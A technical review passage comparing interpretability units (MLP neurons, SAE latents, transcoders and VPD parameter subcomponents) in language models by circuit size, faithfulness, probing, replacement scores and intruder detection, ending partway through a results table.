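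Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. The quantity m that the circuit has to reproduce is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the other form. To test a circuit C, Arora and colleagues use mean ablation. They fix every node outside C at its average value over the dataset, run the model, and measure m. With M for the full model, ∅ for the model with all nodes ablated, and C̄ for everything outside the circuit, the two scores are

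$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}, \qquad \text{completeness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\varnothing)]}.$$

Suppose the average logit difference is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If it is 4.6 when only the circuit is left, faithfulness is 3.6/4 = 0.9. If it is 1.4 when only the circuit is ablated, completeness is 0.4/4 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because ablating it lowers the logit difference as much as ablating everything.

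The MLP bases in this study share a zero point, which makes their scores easier to compare. Fixing all of a layer's neurons at their averages produces the layer's average output, because the down-projection is linear. Fixing all the output's coordinates at their averages produces the same vector, and so does fixing all the latents and the error term of an SAE trained on that output. The residual stream has a different zero point, because ablating it also removes what attention contributes.

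### Measuring the right MLP vector

To choose the nodes, Arora and colleagues scored each one on the 300 training pairs, kept the k nodes with the highest scores, and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs. They began with integrated gradients, a standard way to estimate how much a quantity contributes to an output. If a node has the value v(x) on the prompt and v(x′) on the counterfactual, its score is

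$$\text{Attr}(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{v\,=\,v(x') + \alpha (v(x) - v(x'))} d\alpha\right].$$

The integral is the average slope of m as the node moves from its counterfactual value to its real one. Multiplying this slope by the distance moved gives the estimated effect. The researchers approximated the integral with ten steps, each requiring a backward pass through the model.

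Earlier circuit studies used the coordinates of the MLP output as their neuron baseline. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons before the down-projection instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller at similar scores. They attribute this to the privileged basis that the nonlinearity creates. A neuron's output direction has 4,096 entries in this model, so keeping its contribution can take one node in the neuron basis but a large share of the coordinates in the output basis. Neurons also had more outlier scores than the other bases, so a few of them could account for more of the effect, which fits this explanation.

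The earlier view that neurons give impractically large circuits thus depended partly on a baseline that didn't use neurons in the usual sense. With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, removed the remaining difference. It also multiplies a node's change in value by a gradient, but it computes the gradient in a simplified copy of the model, where most of the nonlinear steps are replaced with linear ones. The copy holds three quantities constant at their values on the current prompt: the attention pattern, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the factor σ(z) in SiLU(z) = z·σ(z), where σ is the logistic function. RelP takes one backward pass instead of ten. The researchers used the copy only to compute the scores, and evaluated the resulting circuits on the original model.

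The gated MLP needs one more correction, because it still multiplies two functions of the input. Suppose a neuron's gate value is 2, its up value is 3 and σ is 1, so the neuron's value is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 × 3 from the gate and 3 × 2 from the up projection, for a total of 12. RelP halves the gradient here, which restores the total to 6. Without this half rule, a path's score would double at every MLP and be 1,024 times too large after ten.

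With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, averaged over the four tasks. This made them similar in size to the circuits of SAE latents. RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and did not help SAEs on the residual stream. The size of a circuit therefore depends on the attribution method as well as the feature basis. Picking the highest-scoring nodes doesn't guarantee the smallest possible circuit, so each result is an upper limit on how many nodes that basis needs. A better method for choosing latents could lower the limit for SAEs.

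On a benchmark whose nodes are attention heads and whole MLPs, RelP did no better than the best older method. For both, faithfulness differed from 1 by an average of 0.08 across circuit sizes.

Several further checks support the result for neurons. MLP neurons gave the sparsest circuits when Arora and colleagues withheld the counterfactual prompts and scored each node against a baseline of zero, and still did when they also set ablated nodes to zero instead of their averages. In Gemma 2 2B, neurons again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did, and in Gemma 2 9B their circuits were also much smaller. In both models, neurons came close to SAEs in sparsity. Using SAEs with 65,000 latents per layer instead of 16,000 made little difference in the 2B model. However, all of these checks use the same four grammatical tasks, so they are weak evidence about other behaviours.

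### What the 200 nodes contain

Each node is one neuron or latent at one token position, so neuron 12056 of layer 19 counts as three nodes in the circuit for "The secretaries near the cars", one each at "secretaries", "near" and "cars". The circuit was the same for all sentences in a task, which is possible because the sentences follow a template that puts corresponding words at the same positions.

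The bases offer very different numbers of nodes to choose from. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, which gives the following totals per token position:

| Basis | Nodes per layer | Nodes in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output coordinates | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| MLP neurons | 14,336 | 458,752 |
| SAE latents | 32,768 | 1,048,576 |

The SAEs had more than twice as many candidate latents as there were neurons, but they did not produce clearly smaller circuits. Naming a latent also adds about 1.2 bits more to the description length than naming a neuron, because there are more latents to choose from.

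Following Marks and colleagues, Arora and colleagues also allowed the SAE's error term to enter a circuit as a single node if its score was high enough. This rule favours the SAEs. Ye and colleagues measured one of the Llama Scope SAEs, on the MLP output of layer 16, and found that it explained 59% of the variance. The error node for that layer would contain the other 41%, spread over 4,096 numbers, yet it counts the same as one latent. A six-token prompt has only 6 × 32 = 192 error nodes, so a circuit of a few hundred nodes can include all of them. Neurons have no error term, so their circuits match the SAEs' without using error nodes.

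Counting nodes also leaves out the connections between them, and a circuit with few nodes can still have too many connections for a person to follow. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed connections between them, starting with the weakest. They had to keep about 100,000 connections for faithfulness to stay above 80%.

To see whether neuron circuits are readable, Arora and colleagues studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic had earlier traced this kind of question with CLTs in a different model. For the Dallas question, they found 257 neurons with high scores and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Across 50 such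 questions, rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

These interventions are good evidence that some neurons have roles we can understand. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because their descriptions were clear, and those neurons make up only 9% of the circuit. The researchers concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

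### Neurons as a replacement for the MLP

Shabalin and Piotrowski used Anthropic's original test, in which the units have to support all of the model's predictions. They kept the k strongest neurons in each layer, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units, and compared the result with open-source transcoders. Without further changes, the neurons did badly, as they had in Anthropic's test. In Gemma 3 4B, their FVU was above 1, probably because this model normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream.

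The researchers then trained a linear correction for each layer. If y is the output of the remaining neurons, the corrected output is

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{recon}}\,y + b.$$

The matrix starts as the identity, and training minimises a combination of FVU and KL divergence. Because y is a linear function of the active neurons, we can merge the matrix with the down-projection. The correction therefore gives each neuron a new output direction without adding any units, so L0 stays the same. But the neurons' outputs no longer exactly match those in the original model, and the method now requires training.

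With this correction, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders in every model tested, but a higher FVU. Adding a skip connection, a trained linear function of the MLP's input, brought the neurons' FVU below that of the transcoders across models but did not improve KL divergence. The skip connection is dense and is not included in L0, so this version is not an entirely sparse description.

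Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The training objective could also explain their results, since they tuned the neurons on KL divergence but compared them with released transcoders without tuning those too. Karvonen showed how much a short round of such tuning can help SAEs.

One of their smaller experiments avoids this problem. They trained two transcoders for the same layer with k = 32 and the same objective, but in one they initialized each latent's encoder along a neuron's direction. This transcoder had a higher FVU than the ordinary one (0.209 against 0.195) but a lower KL divergence (1.16 against 1.29). Staying close to the neurons seems to help preserve the output even when the training objective is the same, but the gain is much too small to settle the larger comparison.

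### Replacement scores

The two kinds of units can also be compared by the graphs that researchers build from them. An attribution graph shows how strongly each token, unit and error term influences later ones on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues' replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output goes back to the input tokens through interpretable units. We start at the output and follow the connections backwards, dividing the influence at each node in proportion to the strength of its inputs, until it ends at a token or an error term. Then

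$$\text{replacement score} = \frac{\text{influence ending at tokens}}{\text{influence ending at tokens} + \text{influence ending at errors}}.$$

For example, suppose 80% of the influence on the output comes from latents and 20% from error terms. If the latents get 75% of their influence from tokens and 25% from earlier error terms, the score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared scores at matched L0 on 30 short prompts. Between 10 and 100 active units per token, transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope collection scored higher than neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. The score is exactly 1 when all neurons are included, because no error remains, whereas a transcoder always leaves some error. In a separate set of graphs, median scores for nine transcoders ranged from 0.40 for Qwen 3 14B to 0.66 for two of the smaller models, with 0.56 for Gemma 3 4B. So in most of these models,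 between a third and a half of the influence on the output came from error terms.

### Probes, bigrams and rare concepts

A dictionary should also contain units for the concepts we care about. Sparse probing tests this by training a simple classifier on a few units. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 113 yes-or-no tasks, on subjects such as sentiment, programming code and factual recall. They report the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With a single unit per task, neurons in Gemma 3 4B reached an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.849 for the transcoder. Neurons scored higher on 70 tasks and lower on 18, and the two tied on 25. Neurons also had the higher average in comparisons with each of the other eight transcoders tested, and they stayed ahead with four or sixteen units.

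In 2025, Ye and colleagues had obtained a less favourable result for neurons by scoring them on SAEBench as if they were SAEs. The table shows their results for a middle layer of each of two models.

| Model | Units | Variance explained | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE latents | 0.699 | 0.846 |
| | All neurons | 1.000 | 0.827 |
| | 10 strongest neurons | 0.160 | 0.768 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SAE latents | 0.594 | 0.879 |
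| | All neurons | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| | 10 strongest neurons | 0.238 | 0.832 |

The SAEs did slightly better than the full set of neurons and clearly better than the ten strongest. Shabalin and Piotrowski's probes used the full set of neuron values, so they could use weak activations too. Shabalin and Piotrowski also split neurons by sign and chose the best layer for each task, whereas these results come from one layer. Their probing result therefore shows that individual neurons carry useful information, but not that a sparse selection of neurons preserves it.

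Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons and SAE latents are similarly interpretable, both on SAEBench and when people inspect them. However, the ten strongest neurons leave most of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, so they describe far less of it than SAE latents do.

Most of the tasks on which transcoders did better involved detecting bigrams, which are pairs of consecutive words. Shabalin and Piotrowski followed this up by probing the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". The negative examples contained only one of the two words, so a unit that responds to "security" alone would not be enough. With one unit, the average AUC was between 0.85 and 0.89 for neurons, depending on the layer, and between 0.96 and 0.99 for transcoder latents. With eight units, both were above 0.98.

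A unit can have a high AUC without representing the phrase, so the researchers also looked at the passage from ordinary web text that activated each chosen unit most strongly. This passage contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases for transcoder latents and 0.0% for neurons. Neurons carry enough information to tell the test sentences apart, but they respond most strongly to something other than the phrase.

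The size of the advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the share that passed the test was 21.7% for a transcoder with nested dictionaries, 2.6% for an ordinary TopK transcoder, and 0.6% for neurons. The advantage also depends on the model. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs and so has far more neurons than a conventional model. Of the chosen neurons in these small MLPs, 20.1% passed the test.

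Interpretability scores show a similar pattern. In another test, a language model saw ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further passage belonged to. The model did about as well with neurons as with transcoder latents when the passages came from the units' strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range of activations.

### Transcoder latents that match neurons

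Attribution graphs made from transcoders and from neurons often contained nearly the same units. To measure the overlap, Shabalin and Piotrowski defined a neuron feature as a transcoder latent whose encoder and decoder directions each have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). A gated neuron's encoder direction is the sum or the difference of its up and gate directions.

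Neuron features are a minority of the latents in each dictionary, but they make up a much larger share of the active latents because they activate, on average, more than ten times as often as the others. The table shows how much the result depends on the threshold and the layers.

| Model | Share of latents (0.6, one layer) | Share of activations (0.6, one layer) | Share of activations (0.7, later half of layers) |
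|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

The single layer is about two thirds of the way through each model. Under the stricter threshold, neuron features made up more than half of activations in the later layers for seven of the 13 transcoders tested. They were less common in early layers, where they made up 22% of activations in the Gemma 3 4B transcoder.

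Ye and colleagues had reported that most transcoder latents have no close counterpart among the neurons, and suggested that transcoders may invent features. This is compatible with Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding, because Ye and colleagues counted latents in the dictionary, while Shabalin and Piotrowski counted activations.

The latents that don't match neurons may still represent something real. To test this, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, the matrices that describe how each one's output responds to small changes in its input. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. Using only the latents that match neurons gave the same similarity, while using only the other latents gave about 0.05. By this measure, the other latents contribute almost nothing to the transcoder's match with the MLP's computation.

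The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In TopK transcoders with about 262,000 latents, 20,400 latents in one run had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of these were neuron features. In JumpReLU transcoders of the same width, about 67,000 latents had a close match, but only about 13,000 latents were neuron features. The claim that neuron features are the only ones a transcoder learns reliably therefore holds at most for TopK training. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain the many other recurring latents.

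A case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B gives causal evidence. Earlier work had traced the calculation to 28 neurons in one layer, and setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a transcoder with about 131,000 latents, 87 wrote to the same part of the residual stream, and removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%. Describing the mechanism therefore takes about a third as many neurons as latents from this transcoder. Of the 87 latents, 63 closely matched neurons, and removing only those left accuracy at 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, which is why Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of training. However, removing all 87 reduced accuracy far more than removing only the 63, so the 24 apparently matter once the others are gone.

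Latents can also simplify a description by combining several neurons into a more meaningful unit, as seems to happen when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red". Three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active during this task, one of which also responds to "transparent" and another to words that sound like "red". A TopK transcoder had latents whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". The output direction of one of these latents had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with a weighted sum of four neurons' directions.

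### Why the results differ

The largest difference is how much the units have to explain. A replacement model has to get every token's probability right on any text, while Arora and colleagues' circuit only has to distinguish two forms of one verb. Mean ablation preserves whatever all the sentences in a task have in common, including the fact that a verb comes next, so the circuit mainly has to carry whether the subject is singular or plural. It can therefore use far fewer neurons. For a six-token prompt, its 200 nodes in 32 layers come to about one neuron per layer and token, compared with the roughly 64 that Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend.

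This also determines how researchers can select the neurons. RelP needs a particular output to attribute, such as a choice between "have" and "has", and can then skip strongly active neurons that don't affect that output. A description meant for all outputs has no such target, so Anthropic's researchers and Shabalin and Piotrowski selected neurons by activation. Arora and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because a model can use many neurons on each token while only a few of them affect a given choice.

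Shabalin and Piotrowski's baseline differs from Anthropic's mainly in its trained correction. Setting thousands of weak neurons to zero removes their combined contribution to the MLP's output. A linear map can restore the part of that contribution that is constant or predictable from the strong neurons. Both teams found that uncorrected neurons did worse than transcoders, so the reversal on KL divergence depends on the correction. Giving transcoders the same tuning would show how much of the neurons' lead comes from the neurons themselves.

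The remaining disagreements depend on how common the tested concept is. Grammatical number affects a large share of English sentences, so a model with a limited number of neurons benefits from devoting some of them to it. A phrase like "prime factors" is rare, so the model can store it across many neurons with little interference, as in the toy models of superposition. A transcoder with 262,000 latents has room to give the phrase its own latent. We should therefore expect neurons to do well on tests of frequent, general features and transcoders on tests of rare, specific ones. Subject-verb agreement is among the language tasks most favourable to neurons, and a circuit for a behaviour that depends on a rare phrase would be a harder test for them.

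## Parameter subcomponents compared with transcoders

A parameter subcomponent is a piece of a weight matrix. Unlike a neuron or a transcoder latent, it has no nonlinear function of its own, and it counts as active when the model's output depends on it. Bushnaq and colleagues compared subcomponents with transcoder latents in the same model. They concede that no like-for-like comparison is straightforward, so they counted active units in three ways.

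Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) splits up the 24 attention and MLP matrices of a four-layer model. These matrices contain 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. The rest are in the embeddings, which VPD does not split.

### Splitting the weights

VPD grew out of a method that Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, tested on toy networks. Each component in that method was a full set of weights for the whole network, so storing a hundred components took a hundred times as much memory as the network itself. VPD instead learns rank-one pieces of single matrices:

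$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top} + \Delta.$$

Piece c takes its input along $V_c$ and writes its output along $U_c$. The remainder Δ is the part of the original weights that the pieces don't cover, and one term in the training loss keeps it small. With all the pieces included and Δ left out, the model's cross-entropy loss is 2.72 instead of 2.71, so the pieces together come close to the original weights. A transcoder isn't constrained to match the weights, so it can be any function of the right form that fits the data.

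Most of the pieces should be unnecessary on a given token. Goodfire, the company behind the research, gives an example in its *Paper Summary*. If a prompt doesn't require the fact that Paris is the capital of France, removing the weights that store this fact should do no harm. VPD therefore trains an auxiliary network to give each piece a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on every token. A piece with g = 1 must be kept, while removing all or part of a piece with g = 0 should leave the output unchanged.

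To enforce this, VPD multiplies each piece by a mask and runs the model with the altered weights:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top}, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. A piece with g = 0.3 can have any strength from 0.3 to 1, and r = 0.5 gives it a strength of 0.65. The altered model should match the original for every choice of r values. This is a stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces together. For example, if two pieces cancel each other out, the model may still match the original without both but not without just one, so VPD has to treat both as important.

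There are far too many combinations to try, so VPD uses two kinds of sample. It draws some r's at random and lets an adversary choose others by gradient ascent, so as to make the KL divergence from the original output as large as possible. (A long enough search by the adversary still finds combinations that wreck the output.) The complete training loss is

$$\tfrac12 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \tfrac12 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + 2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + 10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + 10^{7}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

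The first two terms are the KL divergences for the two kinds of sample, and the last is the mean squared size of the entries of Δ. The other two make the description sparse. For a batch of N tokens, with $g_{t,c}$ for the importance of piece c on token t, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} = \frac1N \sum_c s_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac1N \sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_t g_{t,c}^{\,p}.$$

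The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the importance loss when p is 2 but about 0.4 when p is 0.4, so by the end of training this loss is much closer to a count of the important pieces.

In VPD, the frequency loss favors splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs, but the importance loss does not. Suppose a piece does each job on 500 tokens of a batch. Splitting it into two pieces with one job each leaves the importance loss unchanged, because the total is 1,000 either way, but lowers the sum in the frequency loss from about 9,970 to about 8,970. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen pieces with two jobs in some decompositions, where the sign of the input determined which job a piece did.

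They settled on the logarithm largely by trial and error, but they also give an argument for it in terms of bits. If we store each number in a piece with b bits, the rounding error is proportional to $2^{-b}$. Suppose the damage on each token where the piece matters grows as the n-th power of that error. The total damage over s such tokens is then proportional to $s \cdot 2^{-nb}$, and keeping it below a fixed limit requires

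$$b \ge \tfrac1n \log_2 s + \text{constant}.$$

With n = 2, a piece that matters on four times as many tokens needs one more bit for each of its numbers. A frequently used piece therefore takes more bits to describe, even though it adds no more to L0 on any one token.

### Causal importance and activation

A subcomponent also has an activation in the ordinary sense. For an input x, Bushnaq and colleagues define it as

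$$a_c = \lVert U_c \rVert\, V_c^{\top} x.$$

A piece's activation is the signed size of what it writes. A piece can have a large activation and little causal importance if later parts of the model suppress its effect. Like the neurons of most current models, a piece almost never has an activation of exactly zero. Practically all of the roughly 10,000 pieces in use would therefore count as active on every token if any nonzero activation qualified, compared with an average of 205 when measured by causal importance.

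Going by its published dimensions, the network that estimates the importances has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to describe. It takes as input the activations in front of all 24 matrices at every position in the passage, including positions after the current token. A per-layer transcoder selects its latents with one matrix multiplication on one vector. None of the three counts includes the machinery for choosing units, which a reader who has the list of active units doesn't need. But a better choice of units gives a more accurate description for the same L0, so part of any advantage for VPD may come from how it chooses units rather than from the units themselves.

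The threshold on causal importance also affects the result. The table shows the loss when Bushnaq and colleagues apply different rules to all 24 matrices, without Δ.

| Strength of the pieces | Loss | Rise in loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 0 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 0.01 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths between g and 1 | 2.84 | 0.13 | 26.9% |
| Full if g > 0, otherwise removed | 2.94 | 0.23 | 11.8% |
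| Full if g > 0.1, otherwise removed | 2.95 | 0.24 | 11.3% |
| Full if g > 0.5, otherwise removed | 3.02 | 0.31 | 8.0% |
| Strength equal to g | 2.99 | 0.28 | 9.4% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 increases the loss by only 0.01. The subcomponents with importances in that range therefore do very little, but each still counts as one toward the L0 of 205. Raising the threshold to 0.5 adds another 0.07 to the loss. Random strengths give a lower loss than any of the thresholds, so the supposedly unimportant subcomponents must still contribute something together.

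Bushnaq and colleagues say that their figures for compute recovered, between 8% and 27%, compare well with the 10% that OpenAI's researchers reported for GPT-4 with an SAE in a single layer. They caution that this assumes the two models were about equally well trained for their size. The two papers also measure compute recovered differently. OpenAI's researchers compared against other trained models, while Bushnaq and colleagues used the point in the model's own training run at which it had the same loss. The learning rate is still high partway through a run, so a finished run of the same length would usually reach a lower loss. The VPD percentages are therefore probably somewhat too high.

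The average of 205 active pieces is spread unevenly over the layers, with 44.6 in the first, 18.9 in the second, 49.5 in the third and 92.0 in the fourth. Some pieces are nearly always active, such as two attention pieces that together direct attention to the previous token and are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. In an online discussion, a reader worried that the method depends on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, when the most important circuits may be in use much of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues cited these two pieces in reply, but accepted that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer that are all used on every token.

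### Three ways to count

The comparison with transcoders covers only the MLPs, since transcoders don't describe attention. Bushnaq and colleagues plot the rise in loss against three measures of sparsity:

- active units per module, where a module is one transcoder layer or one weight matrix
- active units per MLP reconstruction, meaning all the units that contribute to one MLP's output
- the total number of weights in the active units

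Suppose every module has 16 active units. As we saw, a per-layer transcoder (PLT) latent has 1,536 weights in this model, and a piece of either MLP matrix has 3,840. An MLP takes one transcoder layer but two matrices. The active weights per MLP are therefore

$$16 \times 1{,}536 = 24{,}576 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2 \times 16 \times 3{,}840 = 122{,}880.$$

At the same L0 per module, VPD uses five times as many weights as a PLT. This agrees with Bushnaq and colleagues' statement that VPD needs two modules per MLP and that a subcomponent has more parameters than a PLT latent.

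The size of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) latent depends on how many layers it writes to. Each latent has 3,840 weights in the first layer, 3,072 in the second, 2,304 in the third and 1,536 in the last. With 16 latents active in each layer, the total is 172,032 active weights, or 43,008 per MLP. An average of 40 latents contribute to each MLP's output, from 16 for the first MLP to 64 for the last.

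| Count with 16 active units per module | PLT | CLT | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per module | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Active units per MLP reconstruction | 16 | 40 | 32 |
| Active weights per MLP | 24,576 | 43,008 | 122,880 |

The paper's footnote on counting describes a CLT latent as writing to every layer. If we took this literally and gave each latent four decoder vectors, it would have 3,840 weights, as many as a subcomponent. The last two CLT entries would then rise to 64 and 61,440. The order of the three methods by weight would stay the same, but CLTs would look considerably less sparse.

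So the same descriptions tie on one count and favour PLTs on all the others. VPD does better than CLTs on one of those and worse on another. The size of the gaps depends on the model's shape. Subcomponents of the MLP input and output matrices are large because an MLP in this model has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A subcomponent of an attention matrix has only 1,536 weights, the same as a PLT latent. In a deeper model, subcomponents would stay the same size, while an early CLT latent would gain a decoder vector with every added layer.

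A PLT would need 80 active latents to use 122,880 weights per MLP. VPD probably uses fewer than 16 pieces per matrix, since 205 pieces across 24 matrices average about 8.5 per matrix. At that average, an MLP's two matrices would use 65,280 weights, about as many as a PLT with 42 or 43 active latents. The true figure for the MLPs may be higher or lower, because the average also includes the attention matrices.

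### Results with standard training

Bushnaq and colleagues trained PLTs and CLTs on the same four-layer model, with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents per layer and an average of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active at a time. They used the usual objective of reproducing the MLP outputs, as Dunefsky and colleagues originally did. Bushnaq and colleagues then replaced all four MLPs at once with transcoders and measured the rise in loss.

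At a given sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did on all three counts. The result for total weights is the most impressive, because each VPD unit adds two and a half times as many weights to that count as a PLT unit does, and VPD needs units from two matrices to describe an MLP. If VPD had done better only on active units per module, the larger size of its units could have explained the result.

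But the test measures the model's output, which VPD trains on, while these transcoders were trained to match each MLP's output separately. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is arguably unfair to the transcoders. As shown earlier, training on the model's output can greatly reduce an SAE's L0 at about the same loss.

VPD also used about 26 times as much training data as the transcoders. It ran for 400,000 steps with 64 sequences of 512 tokens per step, or about 13 billion tokens, while the transcoders were trained on 500 million. Transcoders may need less data because they learn from a direct target at every layer, and more might not have helped them. Still, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the units from the effects of the objective and the amount of training. In their announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues say only that VPD compares "somewhat favourably" with transcoders.

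### Results with matched objectives

For a fairer test, the researchers trained a second set of transcoders to minimise the KL divergence from the original model's output, as VPD does. This requires a decision about what the later transcoders receive as input once the earlier ones have introduced errors. There are three protocols:

- Error-propagating: all four MLPs are gone, and each transcoder receives the stream with the errors of the earlier ones.
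- Clean-input: all four MLPs are gone, but each transcoder receives the stream as the original model computed it.
- Single-layer: only one MLP is gone at a time, and the result is an average over the layers.

The researchers trained PLTs under each protocol and CLTs under the two that replace all the MLPs, with 8, 16 or 32 active latents per layer. They then tested the transcoders under protocols the transcoders weren't trained under. The table gives the rise in loss for PLTs.

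| Training protocol | Tested the same way | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 (clean-input) |
| Clean-input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 (error-propagating) |
| Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 (all four at once) |

When VPD kept every piece with importance above zero, its rise was between 0.32 and 0.42 under all three protocols. It no longer does best under every protocol, because PLTs with 16 active latents had a rise of about 0.23 under the clean-input protocol, compared with 0.42 for VPD. By the arithmetic above, those PLTs use 24,576 weights per MLP. VPD would use that few only if it kept about three pieces per matrix.

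The transcoders' good scores depend heavily on being tested the way they were trained, and CLTs showed the same pattern. Suppose the first transcoder always makes a certain part of its output 10% too small. Under error-propagating training, a later transcoder can learn to add the missing amount. Given a clean input, it still adds that amount, so the stream ends up with too much. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that such transcoders learn to compensate for one another's errors instead of approximating each MLP. If so, a low loss under one protocol is poor evidence that the latents describe what the MLPs do.

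Bushnaq and colleagues attribute VPD's stability to its training, which removes random parts of the weights from random subsets of the matrices, and to the fact that its pieces are parts of the real matrices and work with the model's own nonlinear functions. It may also help that the auxiliary network selects pieces using the original model's activations, so errors in earlier layers need not affect the selection. Under the error-propagating protocol, a transcoder selects its latents using an input that contains those errors.

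However, VPD's stability is not entirely a strength. A perfect description would not increase the loss under any protocol, but an imperfect one should increase it less when it replaces one MLP than when it replaces four. VPD's increase was about as large for one as for four. For single MLPs, the PLTs trained that way did at least 1.7 times better. VPD's increase is also, oddly, larger here, where only the MLPs are replaced, than the 0.23 in the earlier table for all 24 matrices. The two evaluations may have used different text or settings, so it is safer not to combine their numbers.

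The right protocol depends on what the description is for. If transcoders must replace all the MLPs, errors will propagate, so the relevant test is the error-propagating one, where the best PLTs and VPD were about equal. In an attribution graph for a single prompt, error terms restore the original stream at every layer, so each transcoder receives a clean input, and the PLTs trained for clean inputs did better. VPD has the advantage when one description is used in several ways, such as removing some units in one experiment and whole layers of units in another.

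### Intruder detection

Bushnaq and colleagues also used intruder detection to test how interpretable the units are. In this test, a language model sees several passages on which a unit is active and one on which it isn't, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. A VPD unit counted as active where it was causally important.

VPD's interpretability scores were much lower with a threshold of zero than with a threshold of 0.1. At 0.1, subcomponents did about as well as latents from transcoders with the usual training, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the model's output. The transcoders that matched or beat VPD on loss were less interpretable than VPD, and those that were equally interpretable had a higher loss. But the improvement at the higher threshold again shows that many of the 205 active pieces are only weakly active. Comparisons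 should use the same threshold for interpretability and L0, ideally 0.1.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on larger models and got much worse results. Their comparison removes the difference in unit size, because they treat a transcoder as a kind of parameter decomposition. In their notation, a rank-one piece contributes $g_c\,(v_c^{\top}x)\,u_c$ to the output of a matrix. Suppose that $g_c$ is 1 when $v_c^{\top}x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The contribution is then

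$$\text{ReLU}(v_c^{\top}x)\,u_c,$$

which is what a transcoder latent without a constant term would write. On this view, a latent is a rank-one piece that switches itself on, whereas in VPD a separate network does the switching. The other difference is that VPD's pieces have to add up to the original matrix.

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of three models. They trained every method on 2 billion tokens, with an average of 32 active pieces. They also included their own method, ASPD, which learns SAE-like features of the residual stream and uses each feature to switch one piece on or off. ASPD trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's. The table shows how often the judge found the intruder, for 200 pieces per method.

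| Method | GPT-2 small (MLP input matrix) | Gemma 2 2B (MLP output matrix) | Qwen 3 8B (attention output matrix) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
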